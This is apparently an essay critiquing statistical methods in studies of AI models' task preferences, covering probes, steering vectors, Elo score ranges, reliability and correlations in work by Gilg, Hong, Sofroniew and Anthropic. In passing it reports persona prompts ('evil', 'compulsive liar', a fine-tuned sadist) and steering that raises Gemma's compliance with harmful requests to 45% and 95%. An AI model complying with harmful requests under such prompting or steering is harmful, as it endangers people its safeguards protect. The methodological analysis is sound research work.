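A descriptive probe should give a task the same score whatever the model currently prefers. To test whether their probe was descriptive, Gilg and colleagues added prompts such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" and measured how much the predicted scores and the actual choices changed. For tasks about the subject named in the prompt, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. In a harder version, they embedded the subject in a different kind of task, such as a maths problem about cheese, and the correlation was still 0.86.

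They also changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, from an interest in some subject to a dislike of it. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen, the predicted score for the task about that subject changed more than the score for any of the other 49 tasks. A fixed detector of topic or harmfulness could not produce these results. But a probe that detected a match between the task and the interests in the prompt could, so the results don't rule out a form of compliance with the prompt.

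The evil persona provides a test with harmful tasks. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with benign rewrites on the same topics, added a reply that fulfilled each request, and applied the probe at the end of the reply. The average predicted score for harmful tasks minus that for benign ones was:

| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
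| Text embedding | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The probe on Gemma's activations reversed its ranking, but the text-embedding probe did not. Topic can't explain the reversal because the two tasks in each pair share a topic, and harmfulness can't explain it because a task's harmfulness doesn't depend on the persona. The text-embedding probe's gap also shrank by about two-thirds, so the text of the conversation accounts for part of the change. The reversal appeared only on Gemma at the end of the reply. On Qwen, and at the end of the user's message on both models, the gap shrank towards zero without changing sign.

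### The same meaning in different contexts

The results on unseen topics are some evidence that the vector represents the same thing for different kinds of task. Gilg and colleagues also applied the probes, which they had trained only on tasks, to true and false statements. The average predicted scores of the two groups were about 1.9 standard deviations apart on Gemma and 1.3 on Qwen. Under a prompt that described a compulsive liar, Gemma's gap reversed to −1.84. Differences in topic or harmfulness are unlikely to explain these results. However, the text-embedding probe separated true from false statements about as well, and its gap also reversed under an instruction to lie, so the results are little evidence about Gemma's own valuations.

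To test whether the vector keeps its meaning across personas, the researchers collected new choices under each persona, fitted new scores to them, and applied the probe trained on the default assistant to activations recorded under that persona. The evil persona's scores correlated at −0.146 with the default assistant's, but the probe's predictions correlated at +0.243 with the evil persona's scores. Gilg and colleagues argue that a probe that only predicted the default assistant's preferences could not do better than −0.146.

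This isn't strictly true, because the probe reproduces the default scores imperfectly. If its predictions had a correlation of 0.867 with the default scores and never changed with the persona, their correlation with the evil persona's scores could be anywhere from −0.62 to 0.37. For it to be 0.243, the part of the predictions unrelated to the default scores would need a correlation of about 0.74 with the evil persona's scores, which is unlikely. A better baseline would be to run the probe on the same tasks without the persona prompt and compare those predictions with the evil persona's scores.

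The correlation of 0.243 is also small and accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the evil persona's scores. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reported a correlation of −0.16 for the same persona with a slightly different set-up, so the positive sign may not be robust.

The results across all seven personas are more convincing. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on each persona, including the default assistant, and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted the new persona's scores better than the training persona's own scores did, with an average correlation of about 0.44. But among the six prompted personas, the predictions still resembled the training persona's scores (0.67) more than the tested persona's (0.43). The personas seem to share part of their representation of preference, and a probe trained on one remains biased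 towards it. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same total of 2,000 tasks, raised the average correlation on new personas from 0.49 to 0.71.

Changing a persona through training may differ from changing it with a prompt. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen into a sadistic character and found that probes barely transferred, with correlations of −0.10 from the default model to the sadist and 0.05 in the other direction. In the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the standard model transferred to 11 fine-tuned characters better than the correlation between the standard model's scores and the characters' scores would predict. However, the researchers picked the best layer for each character, which favours the probe. Anyone who reuses a probe after further training should therefore check that it still predicts new pairwise choices.

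## What a narrow or wide score range does to effect sizes

Steering studies often report their results as a change in preference scores. For example, Sofroniew and colleagues raised the average score of 32 activities by 212 Elo points with their "blissful" vector. How much that means depends on the score range, or how spread out the scores were before steering. Researchers measure the range as either the standard deviation of the scores or the highest score minus the lowest. A rise of 212 points takes an activity past most of the others if all the scores lie within 300 points of one another, but past only a few if they span 3,000.

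Comparing the ranges of two studies is difficult, because a range also depends on how the researchers collected the judgements and computed the scores.

### What sets the range

The main influences are:

- how decisive the model is, meaning how far its choice probabilities are from 50%
- which items the researchers chose
- whether they recorded hard or soft outcomes
- whether they averaged the outcomes over both presentation orders
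- the prior or penalty on large scores, in a joint fit
- K and the number of passes, in sequential Elo

Only decisiveness is a fact about the model's preferences. The table shows how much the method can matter for a single pair. The model's true chance of picking the better item is 90% in every row except the second.

| Method or model | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Soft outcomes, fitted until the scores settle | 382 |
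| The same method, with a model twice as decisive in log-odds (98.8%) | 763 |
| Soft outcomes averaged over both orders, with a position bias of 2 log-odds | 207 |
| Soft outcomes from ten comparisons, with a normal prior of standard deviation 1 on each score | 267 |
| Soft outcomes, sequential Elo with K = 4, stopped after ten updates | 30 |
| The same hard win every time, sequential Elo with K = 32, after 1,000 updates | 1,025 |

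The same 90% preference can appear as a gap of 30 points or of 1,025. Some changes in method alter the gap more than doubling the model's decisiveness does.

The choice of items has a similar effect on a whole set of scores. Hong's average Elo scores for Llama 3.1 8B across eight categories of activities run from 621 for misaligned activities to 1310 for self-curiosity, a range of 689 points. Without the misaligned, aversive and unsafe activities, the lowest category would be the neutral one at 983, and the range would be about 327 points, even though Llama's preferences among the remaining activities would be the same.

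When each comparison counts as a full win for the option with the higher logit, the score range depends on the Elo settings and on how consistently the model's choices follow one order, not on how strongly it prefers each winner. By a rough calculation, with K = 32 and ten passes through all the pairs, a model that never contradicted itself about 64 items would spread them over about 2,500 to 3,000 points, even if it gave the preferred item in each pair a probability of only 51%.

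### Testing the explanation for Llama's small shifts

In Hong's replication, the average shifts were −4.6 points for "content" and +0.7 for "hostile", compared with +212 for "blissful" and −303 for "hostile" in Claude.

Hong attributes the difference in size to the logits. He says Llama's logits for A and B are close together, so its choice probabilities stay near 50% and its Elo scores are bunched. Steering then changes the probabilities, and therefore the scores, only a little. He reports score ranges of about 690 points for Llama and 2,500 for Claude, a ratio of 3.6.

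The 690 is the gap between the highest and lowest category averages, while the 2,500 is the gap between the highest and lowest single activities. Averages over eight activities vary less than single activities do. Hong's plot of single activities for Llama runs from 400 to 1,600, so the comparable range is at most about 1,200 points. Claude's 64 scores run from 521 to 2,885, a range of 2,364, about twice as wide as Llama's.

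Hong also used soft outcomes, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues appear to have used hard ones. If so, Claude's wide range isn't evidence of large logit gaps, because the ratings didn't take the size of the gaps into account. Sofroniew and colleagues also don't give K or the number of passes, and Hong says the Elo settings are probably the most important detail missing from the original paper.

Even a 3.6-fold difference in range would be too small to explain the gap between the two models' shifts. Claude's shift was 46 times as large as Llama's for the pleasant emotion and more than 400 times as large for "hostile". If shifts shrank in proportion to the range, Llama's would have been about 59 and 84 points in size, but its shift for the pleasant emotion was 4.6 points.

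The argument about logits has a separate problem. As an illustration, Hong supposes that steering raises a logit gap from 2.0 to 3.0 in Claude and from 0.3 to 0.5 in Llama. But this assumes that steering adds five times as much to Claude's gap, which is the difference that needs explaining. If steering added 0.2 in both models, the results would be:

| Logit gap before | Logit gap after | Choice probability | Change in Elo points |
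|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 57.4% to 62.2% | 35 |
| 2.0 | 2.2 | 88.1% to 90.0% | 35 |

The same change in log-odds changes the probability more for a pair with a smaller starting gap. Once Elo scores have settled, a change of 0.2 in log-odds equals 35 points whatever the starting gap, so small gaps alone don't make the shifts in score small. Stopping the updates too early could shrink these shifts, but this is unlikely to be the main cause here, because each pass gave every Llama activity 63 updates with K = 32. That is enough for ratings from soft outcomes to get close to their final values within a few passes.

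Averaging over both orders is a more plausible contributor. Suppose two activities are evenly matched and steering adds 0.2 to the log-odds of picking one. Averaging the probabilities reduces the change in score from 35 points to 15 with a position bias of 2, and to 2.5 with a bias of 4. Position bias would also narrow Llama's baseline range, so it could account for part of both results. Hong evaluated every pair in both orders, so his data should show how strong the bias was.

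Hong's choice of layer may also have made the shifts smaller. He steered about two-thirds of the way through Llama, whereas Gilg and colleagues found that steering Gemma-3-27B's choices worked mainly between layers 17 and 26 of 62, or 27% to 42% of the way through. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) steered the same Llama model at layer 16 of 32 and reports that most of its results hold there. This doesn't establish the best layer for Hong's experiment, but trying earlier layers is an obvious next step.

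### What an average shift can hide

A small average shift can also come from large shifts in opposite directions, which is how Hong explains the reversed sign in Llama. If the 12 aversive, misaligned and unsafe activities that he steered fell by 100 points each and the other 20 rose by about 53, the average shift would still be −4.6. We therefore can't tell from the reported average whether steering had little effect on Llama or large effects that cancelled out.

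Some of Hong's other results suggest that the shifts of individual activities were small too. He writes that in a plot of scores before and after "hostile" steering, the activities stay "on or slightly above the diagonal". In his earlier run without misaligned or unsafe activities, "grateful" steering shifted scores by an average of only 0.5 points, although the aversive activities could still have cancelled some of the gains among the others. Publishing the shift for each activity would show whether the individual shifts were small.

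The average shift also depends on how many items the researchers steer. If the total of all ratings is fixed, any points that the steered items gain must come from the controls. Let f be the share of items steered and m their average rise. The controls then fall by an average of m × f/(1 − f), and the gap between the two groups changes by

m + m × f/(1 − f) = m/(1 − f)

With half the items steered, the gap changes by 2m, which gives the 424 points for "blissful". If the researchers had steered a different number of Claude's 64 activities, the same change in the gap would have produced a different average:

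| Activities steered | Average rise of steered activities | Average fall of controls |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 371 | 53 |
| 32 | 212 | 212 |
| 56 | 53 | 371 |

A study that steers most of its items will report a smaller effect than one that steers a few, even if each comparison between a steered item and a control changes by the same amount. Measuring the change in the gap between steered and control items avoids this problem. For Llama, this change was −9.2 points with "content" and +1.4 with "hostile".

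### Dividing by the baseline standard deviation

A common way to compare effects on different scales is to divide each shift by the standard deviation of the scores before steering. This cancels the unit, so it doesn't matter whether a study uses log-odds, Elo points or Thurstone units.

The published figures limit how large or small the standardised shift could be in each study. Claude's scores range from 521 to 2885 with an average of 1500, so their standard deviation cannot exceed 1164. The "blissful" shift was therefore at least 0.18 standard deviations. If the true standard deviation was about 600, roughly a quarter of the range, the shift was about 0.35. For Llama, the differences between the category averages alone give a standard deviation of 263, and differences within categories can only add to it. The "content" shift was therefore at most 0.017 standard deviations in size. Claude's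 standardised shift was thus at least about ten times the size of Llama's.

Standardising scores hides how decisive the model is. Suppose a model is nearly indifferent between all its items, so the standard deviation of their scores is only 20 points. A shift of 20 points would count as one standard deviation, which sounds large, but it would raise an item's chance of being chosen only from 50% to 53%.

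The standardised effect size also depends on which items are included. The category averages for Llama have a standard deviation of 263 across all eight categories and about 118 without the misaligned, aversive and unsafe ones. A shift of 20 points would be 0.08 standard deviations in the full set and 0.17 in the smaller one. Adding very unpopular items therefore makes every standardised effect smaller. Noise in the scores does the same by widening their spread, so a study with few comparisons per item may understate its effects.

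Researchers should use the baseline standard deviation for every vector they test, because steering can change the spread of the scores as well as their average. If they recalculated it after each run, a vector that widened the spread would seem to have a weaker effect than one that didn't.

Gilg and colleagues standardised Gemma's scores within each persona before comparing which topics the personas preferred, because the fitted scores have no fixed zero or unit. The standardised scores are suitable for comparing patterns of preference, but they can't be used to tell whether the slacker persona holds its preferences more weakly than the mathematician does.

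### Reporting the change in choice probability

Researchers can avoid the score scale by measuring how often the model picks steered items over a fixed set of unsteered reference items. For 32 steered activities, they could choose ten reference activities from across the baseline ranking. Comparing each steered activity with each reference activity in both orders takes 640 calls before steering and another 640 for each vector, compared with 4,032 for a complete round of 64 activities. The average change in choice probability doesn't depend on K, a prior or a fixed total of points.

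The published Elo shifts allow a rough conversion. It assumes standard Elo points and ratings that match the model's choice probabilities:

| Model and vector | Change in the gap between groups | An even choice becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, "blissful" | +424 | 92% |
| Claude, "hostile" | −606 | 3% |
| Llama, "content" | −9.2 | 48.7% |
| Llama, "hostile" | +1.4 | 50.2% |

The figures for Claude are less reliable than they look. When ratings are computed from hard outcomes, which record only the option chosen in each comparison, the gap between two ratings may not match the real probability of choosing one option over the other.

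The result still depends on the reference items. If the model already prefers every reference item to the steered activity, a large change in log-odds may hardly alter its choices. Publishing the probability for each pair lets readers see where this happens. It also lets them see any difference between the two presentation orders, which an average would hide.

### Reporting results by category

Separate averages for helpful, neutral and harmful activities show whether opposite shifts have cancelled out. But each category in Hong's experiment contained only four steered activities. If the shifts within a category have a standard deviation of 40 points, an average of four has a standard error of 20, so a category shift of 30 points could easily be noise. Category averages can also hide one unusual activity, which is a reason to publish the individual shifts too.

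With a fixed total, the categories also affect one another's scores. Suppose steering makes four helpful activities 80 points more attractive relative to everything else and changes nothing about the other 60. The four will rise by 75 points and the other 60 will fall by 5. A reader who looked only at the unsafe activities might think steering had made them less attractive. Reporting the unsteered activities in each category helps prevent this mistake, since they would show the same 5-point fall.

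### Using one pipeline for every model

The most direct way to remove differences in method is to collect and score the choices identically for every model. Much of this needs no new model calls. Hong could use his saved logits to compute hard outcomes for Llama and see how far the range widens. If Anthropic kept the logits for Claude, it could compute soft outcomes and see how far the range narrows.

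Gilg and colleagues used nearly the same pipeline for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, including the same rule for setting the steering strength. Steering changed the choice probability by 0.94 in Gemma and by at most 0.06 in Qwen. They measured these effects without using scores, so Elo settings can't explain the difference.

Identical settings can still suit one model better than another. In Gemma, steering worked mainly between 27% and 42% of the model's depth, and best at 37%. Gilg and colleagues tested no layers in that range in Qwen, where they tried six layers at 25%, 50%, 58%, 69%, 79% and 90% of its depth. They tried strengths of up to 40 times the usual limit in Qwen, but only at the 79% layer, where the change in probability stayed between 0.05 and 0.17. They also used only ten pairs for Qwen, compared with 150 for the main Gemma result. A fairer comparison would search each model's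 layers and strengths equally thoroughly on one set of pairs, then measure the effect on another set.

### Floor and ceiling effects

A floor or ceiling effect occurs when an item has little room left to move on the scale. Choice probabilities have a floor at 0% and a ceiling at 100%, so the same change in log-odds has very different effects depending on the starting point:

| Starting probability | After adding 1 to the log-odds | Rise in percentage points |
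|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40.5% | 20.5 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 80% | 91.6% | 11.6 |
| 90% | 96.1% | 6.1 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 |

A researcher who measured only probabilities might conclude that steering works well on activities with average scores and hardly at all on favourites, even though it shifted the log-odds of both equally.

Log-odds have no such limits, but they are difficult to measure near the extremes. A rise from 99% to 99.6% is almost impossible to detect with 100 sampled answers, though token logits can show it. With hard outcomes, an activity that already wins all 126 of its comparisons will have the same recorded results however strongly steering favours it. An average shift from hard outcomes therefore depends on how many steered items started near the top or bottom.

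Floors can also hide a difference between two starting points. Gilg and colleagues measured how often Gemma complied with harmful requests. Both the default assistant and the evil persona started at 0%. Under the same positive steering, compliance rose to 45% for the assistant and 95% for the persona. Steering may have had a stronger effect on the persona, or the persona may have been closer to complying before steering began. The starting rates can't settle which, because zero compliant responses in 20 trials, for example, is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%.

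Some ceilings come from the model's response to steering rather than from the measurement scale, so changing from probabilities to log-odds would not remove them. When Gilg and colleagues steered one of two benign tasks positively, the chance of picking it stayed at about 50%, although it had plenty of room to rise. Under the evil persona, which dislikes constructive tasks, steering a single benign task positively raised the chance of picking it above 70%.

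This ceiling affected one of the general conclusions. In an early sample of mostly benign pairs, steering a task's appeal down seemed to work two to three times as well as steering it up. In a sample balanced between benign and harmful tasks, this difference appeared only when both tasks were benign. For the other pairs, steering up and steering down had similar effects.

To reduce floor and ceiling effects, researchers can measure steering on pairs where the baseline choice probability is between about 20% and 80%. They should select these pairs using one baseline run and measure their baseline probabilities in another. Otherwise, some pairs will qualify only by chance, and their measured probabilities will move back towards the extremes without any steering. This selection also leaves out items that the model almost always accepts or rejects. If those items are of interest, as harmful requests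 often are, the change in token logits is a better measure.

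## What a narrow score range does to correlations

A narrow score range can make a steering shift look small, but halving every score or converting log-odds to Elo points doesn't change a correlation. Pearson's correlation, the usual measure of how closely two quantities follow a straight line, divides each quantity by its own standard deviation, which cancels any positive constant that multiplies every score. Claude's 64 scores cover about twice as many Elo points as Llama's, yet the correlation with a pleasant emotion was 0.71 in Claude and 0.70 in Llama.

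A narrow score range lowers a correlation when measurement noise doesn't shrink along with the scores, or when the researcher has studied only items with similar scores. A scale that compresses gaps more at its ends than in its middle also changes the correlation.

### Noise and reliability

Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that isn't measurement error:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

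A true score here means the score that the same method would give with unlimited comparisons. If the errors are independent, the correlation that a researcher observes is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the other measure)

Suppose each score has a standard error of 30 Elo points, the other measure has no error, and the true correlation is 0.70:

| Standard deviation of true scores | Reliability | Observed correlation |
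|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 60 points | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 30 points | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 15 points | 0.20 | 0.31 |

A narrow score range matters when researchers compare models. If one model is less decisive than another about the same items, its true scores lie closer together, but with the same number of comparisons its errors are about as large. Its scores will therefore correlate less with other measures, even if its preferences are related to those measures in the same way.

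Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability undoes the effect, but it also increases the uncertainty. With 64 items, an observed correlation of 0.49 has a 95% interval from 0.28 to 0.66. If the reliability is 0.50, the corrected interval is 0.39 to 0.93. Collecting more comparisons per item is a better solution.

### Estimating the reliability

Education researchers have studied this problem in comparative judgement, where assessors compare two pieces of student work at a time. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies describe two widely used estimates, split-halves reliability and scale separation reliability.

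The split-half estimate starts from the correlation r between scores fitted to two random halves of the comparisons. Each set of scores uses only half the data, so r understates the reliability of scores fitted to all of it. The Spearman-Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), corrects for this, so a correlation of 0.60 between halves implies a reliability of 0.75. If both halves use the same prompt wordings, the effects of wording count as part of the true scores and the estimate will be too high. Putting different wordings in each half avoids this.

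Researchers can calculate separation reliability from a single fit by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the fitted scores, then dividing the result by that variance. *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* interprets it as the proportion of true variance in the estimated scores. Scores with a standard deviation of 120 points and standard errors of 40 points have a separation reliability of (14,400 − 1,600)/14,400 = 0.89.

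Adaptive pairing, which matches items with similar current scores, can inflate this reliability figure. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* reports that Bramley's 2015 simulations convinced him that published reliabilities were too high for this reason, and that the team behind the software developed a fix. Digital Assess, a company that runs such assessments, also made its pairing less adaptive because of this concern.

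For example, suppose all the items are equally attractive, but one wins its first five comparisons by luck and then splits its next 45 evenly. If those 45 opponents are average items, it ends about 35 Elo points above average. Under adaptive pairing, it instead meets opponents that currently score, say, 200 points above average. An even split with them seems to confirm that it belongs at their level, and it ends about 217 points above average. Those opponents may also have scored high by luck, and few later comparisons with lower-scoring items remain to correct any of these scores. The fitted scores therefore spread out even though the true scores are equal.

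Splitting adaptive data into halves doesn't solve the problem, because the same chance results early on determined the pairings in both halves. It is safer to run the whole procedure twice from the start and correlate the two sets of scores.

### Range restriction

Range restriction occurs when the items in a study vary less than those in the wider set of interest, for example because the researcher left out harmful tasks. It lowers a correlation even when the scores contain no noise, because the same unexplained variation is larger relative to the differences between scores.

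A standard formula, usually credited to the psychologist Robert Thorndike, gives the size of the effect:

restricted r = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here r is the correlation in the full set, and u is the standard deviation of the selected items' scores divided by that of the full set. If r is 0.70, the formula gives:

| Spread of selected items, as a share of the full spread | Correlation |
|---|---|
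| 100% | 0.70 |
| 75% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.44 |
| 25% | 0.24 |

The formula assumes that the relation is a straight line, that points scatter equally around it everywhere, and that the researcher selected items by their scores. Under these assumptions the slope stays the same when the range narrows, so reporting it alongside the correlation helps readers compare sets with different ranges.

A narrow score range and noisy estimates often occur together. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 100 points and their estimates have standard errors of 30, a true correlation of 0.70 is observed as 0.67. Selecting items with half that spread lowers the true correlation to 0.44 and the reliability to 0.74, so the observed correlation falls to 0.38.

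Thorndike's formula doesn't apply when a model is less decisive about the same items. All the gaps between scores then shrink together, which lowers the correlation only because noise makes up a larger share of the variation in scores. A researcher therefore shouldn't use the ratio of Claude's score range to Llama's to adjust Llama's correlations upwards.

### Saturation

Saturation squeezes large gaps more than small ones. Suppose nine items are spaced 1 apart in log-odds, and some other quantity rises in equal steps with them. The correlation between that quantity and the scores is then exactly 1. But if the researcher replaces the scores with each item's chance of beating a reference item, the correlations become:

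| Reference item | Pearson's correlation | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The middle item | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| The lowest item | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Squeezing the scores together doesn't change Spearman's correlation as long as the items stay in the same order, because it uses only their ranks. Squeezing both ends of the range equally lowers Pearson's correlation only slightly. Squeezing one end lowers it much more, because the top few items all win nearly 100% of the time and the relation is no longer close to a straight line.

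If Spearman's correlation is clearly higher than Pearson's, the researcher should plot the data and look for a bend. A few extreme items can also make the two differ. Spearman's correlation does not correct for range restriction, and it can be unreliable near a floor or ceiling, where items may tie or noise may decide their order.

### Extreme groups and categories

Choosing only items with unusually high or low scores makes a correlation larger, the opposite of range restriction. If the correlation across a large, normally distributed set is 0.40, it rises to 0.51 among the top and bottom quarters and to 0.62 among the top and bottom tenths. The larger figures are correct for the selected items, but they overstate how well the scores track the other measure across ordinary items.

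A set made of distinct categories can produce a high correlation even if the two measures are unrelated within every category. Suppose half the activities are harmful and half pleasant, and pleasant ones have both higher scores and higher "blissful" activations on average. Within each half, the activations contain no information about the scores. The overall correlation then depends only on how far apart the halves are:

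| Distance between the two averages, in within-group standard deviations | Overall correlation | Correlation within each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0 |

A gap of three standard deviations between harmful and pleasant activities would be enough to produce nearly all of the 0.71 correlation that Sofroniew and colleagues found for the "blissful" vector. A correlation produced this way would still show that the vector separates harmful from pleasant activities, but not that it tracks how much the model prefers one pleasant activity to another.

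Researchers can report both relations as follows:

1. Calculate the overall correlation across all the items.
2. Subtract each category's average score and average activation from the values of its items.
3. Correlate the remaining differences across all the items, which gives the pooled within-category correlation.
4. Plot the items with a different colour for each category.

Scores vary less within a category than across the whole set, which can itself lower the correlation, so a lower correlation within categories doesn't prove that the categories explain everything. If the spread within categories is half the overall spread, Thorndike's formula predicts that an overall correlation of 0.71 will fall to about 0.45. This is only a guide, because the items are grouped by category, not by score. A within-category correlation near 0.45 would fit a single relation across the whole set, whereas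 one near zero would mean that differences between categories produce the overall correlation.

Single categories are usually too small to analyse separately. With eight activities in a category, chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.71 in either direction. Pooling eight such categories reduces this to about 0.26. Among three of the unsafe activities, for example, the one with the highest score, stalking an ex-partner, also has the highest "hostile" activation, the reverse of the overall pattern. But their scores lie within 28 Elo points of one another, so their order may well be noise. Anyone can calculate the pooled figure from the published values.

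### Intervals and many tests

The usual 95% interval for a correlation comes from Fisher's transformation:

1. Calculate z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). For r = 0.71, z is 0.887.
2. Calculate the standard error of z, which is 1/√(n − 3). With 64 items it is 0.128.
3. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.636 and 1.138.
4. Convert both values back to correlations, which gives 0.56 and 0.81.

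This interval assumes that the items are independent. Eight ways of asking for help with a crime don't provide eight independent pieces of evidence, because they tend to have similar scores and similar activations. If the 64 activities contain only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, the interval around 0.71 is much wider:

| Equivalent number of independent items | 95% interval |
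|---|---|
| 64 | 0.56 to 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.33 to 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.01 to 0.94 |

A bootstrap that resamples whole categories accounts for this clustering, but eight categories are too few for an accurate interval. Adding categories therefore helps more than adding items to existing ones.

A separate problem is that testing many vectors produces some significant correlations by chance. With 64 independent items, a single correlation is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 0.25 in size. Among 171 vectors unrelated to the scores, about nine would pass that test. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold to about 0.44. The correlations for "blissful" and "hostile" pass it easily, but many of the 139 Llama vectors with correlations above 0.3 may not.

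Bonferroni is too strict because many emotion vectors are nearly the same. A permutation test accounts for this similarity. The researcher shuffles the scores among the activities, calculates all 171 correlations and records the largest in absolute size, then repeats this about 1,000 times. An observed correlation is significant if its absolute size exceeds 95% of those maximums. Shuffling individual scores treats the activities as independent, so this test doesn't account for clustering.

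Even when the best vector passes such a test, its correlation is probably somewhat too high, because the researcher chose the vector for having the highest correlation. Choosing the vector on one set of activities and measuring its correlation on new ones removes this bias.

### Anthropic's task-preference correlations

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a much larger set of preference scores. A language model wrote 3,600 tasks, of which 3,170 resembled everyday requests and 430 covered unusual topics, including harmful requests and "high-agency" tasks that let the model doing them choose what to explore. Anthropic showed models pairs of tasks and asked them to complete the one they preferred. A judge model separately rated every task on seven dimensions.

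Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty predicted the Elo scores best. Mythos Preview's scores had the highest correlation with difficulty of any model tested, and were the only ones with a statistically significant positive correlation with agency. Anthropic shows these correlations in a chart, from which *Task Preferences*, an unofficial summary, estimates the correlation with difficulty at roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

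With 3,600 independent tasks, any correlation above 0.033 is statistically significant, but a correlation that small accounts for only 0.1% of the variance. The correlation with agency could be real and still be of very little use for predicting which tasks the model picks. It also depends partly on how many high-agency tasks are in the set, and Anthropic added some deliberately.

Harmful tasks can raise some correlations with preference and lower others. Suppose 200 of the 3,600 tasks are harmful and score three standard deviations below the rest on average. If harmlessness is a yes-or-no rating, these tasks alone produce a correlation of 0.57 with preference, even if nothing about harmlessness affects the model's choices among the other 3,400. They also widen the overall spread of scores, so if they are as difficult as the other tasks on average, a correlation of 0.50 between difficulty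 and preference falls to 0.41. Publishing each correlation with and without the harmful tasks would show how much they change it.

Noise could distort comparisons between models because it weakens correlations more when a model's true scores span a narrow range. Anthropic used 50 Swiss rounds, which pair tasks with similar results so far. With about 50 comparisons per task, each score has a standard error of at least 49 Elo points. A true correlation of 0.50 with difficulty would appear as 0.49 if a model's true scores had a standard deviation of 200 points, but as 0.36 if the standard deviation were 50. Anthropic reports that the correlation with difficulty seems to rise with capability. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models also tend to choose more decisively, which widens the range of their scores, so higher reliability may explain part of the rise.

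Swiss rounds are a form of adaptive pairing, so separation reliability would be a poor check, and Anthropic's tests of different question wordings are more useful. Scores from most wordings correlated with one another at between 0.73 and 0.89. If the errors in separate runs are independent, noise can only lower these correlations, which suggests a reliability of at least about 0.73. The exception was a wording that asked which task seemed most helpful. Its scores correlated with the standard scores at 0.48, and correcting for a reliability of 0.73 in both runs raises this only to 0.66. Noise therefore doesn't explain the difference, which supports Anthropic's conclusion that the model's preferences diverge from its judgements of helpfulness.

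Chance isn't a good explanation for the strongest emotion correlations either, which for Mythos Preview were 0.50 for "awestruck" and −0.61 for "indifferent". With 3,600 independent tasks, the strongest correlation among 171 unrelated vectors would typically be only about 0.05. But the content of the tasks could produce these correlations. When Anthropic asked which task was most helpful, the strongest positive correlation was with "desperate" (0.48), perhaps because the tasks that seem most helpful often come from desperate users.

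### Changing one property at a time

Difficulty correlated with complexity at 0.83 and with novelty at 0.76 in the Mythos Preview tasks, so the overall correlations can't show which of the three the model prefers. Anthropic used a better design for Claude Opus 4.8, rewriting each of 50 tasks to vary a single property, such as difficulty or harm, while keeping the others constant. The researchers then compared the rewritten tasks with a fixed set of reference tasks and calculated a preference slope, the average change in win rate for each extra point on the varied property. They calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping over whole families of rewritten tasks, which avoids treating versions of the same task as independent.

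The design shows that a single correlation with difficulty can mislead. All the models preferred moderately difficult tasks to very easy or very hard ones, and Opus 4.8's preference peaked earlier and declined fastest. For a relation of this shape, the correlation depends on which difficulties the set contains. Suppose a model likes tasks of difficulty 5 best, and its preference score falls with the square of the distance from 5:

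| Difficulties in the set | Pearson's correlation with preference |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.96 |
| 0 to 7 | 0.83 |
| 0 to 10 | 0 |
| 5 to 10 | −0.96 |

The researcher needs to show the whole curve, because the relation changes direction and neither Spearman's correlation nor a slope can capture that. Anthropic showed the curve for Claude Opus 5, which had no clear preference between the hardest and easiest versions of tasks. Mythos 5 clearly preferred the hardest versions, and Opus 4.8 preferred the easiest.

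The newer experiments, reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, also separate two kinds of agency. Outcome agency is freedom to decide what the result of a task will be, and method agency is freedom to decide how to do it. Mythos 5.1 strongly preferred tasks with more outcome agency and slightly preferred those with more method agency. Each comparison varied agency within a family of otherwise similar tasks, so these preferences can't come from a few unusual high-agency tasks. These results don't establish that the earlier agency correlation for Mythos Preview had the same cause.

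Correlations between models' scores should also be checked for clustering. Anthropic reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 across 3,640 tasks, and 0.78 between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Some of this agreement comes from tasks that every model avoids. For each other model tested, at least 80% of Opus 5's 50 most avoided tasks were in that model's bottom tenth. By a rough calculation, if two models had the same bottom tenth but their rankings were otherwise unrelated, their rank correlation would be 0.27. With a shared bottom tenth, correlations of 0.88 and 0.78 would still require correlations of about 0.84 and 0.70 across the remaining tasks, so the models' agreement extends well beyond the tasks they all avoid.

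## Testing whether the scores predict other behaviour

Preference scores can predict held-out comparisons well without predicting anything else the model does, because held-out comparisons are the same kind of question as those used to fit the scores. Zhou and Ackerman's scores predicted 94% of held-out choices, but nothing depended on those answers. A person can judge that saving 1,000 strangers is better than saving one without working harder to save the 1,000. This judgement is an evaluation, whereas motivation means acting differently to bring about the better outcome. Researchers have to look at other behaviour to find motivation.

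Researchers have tried several kinds of test. A match between scores and behaviour can have another explanation in each:

| Test | What researchers measure | Another explanation for a match |
|---|---|---|
| Other choices | Whether the model picks high-scoring items in a new setting | The new question may be the old one reworded |
| Advice | Whether it recommends high-scoring items to a user | It may think they suit the user better |
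| Refusals | Whether it declines more often when low-scoring items are involved | Safety training may cause both |
| Effort | Whether it works harder when a high-scoring outcome is at stake | The tasks may differ in difficulty |
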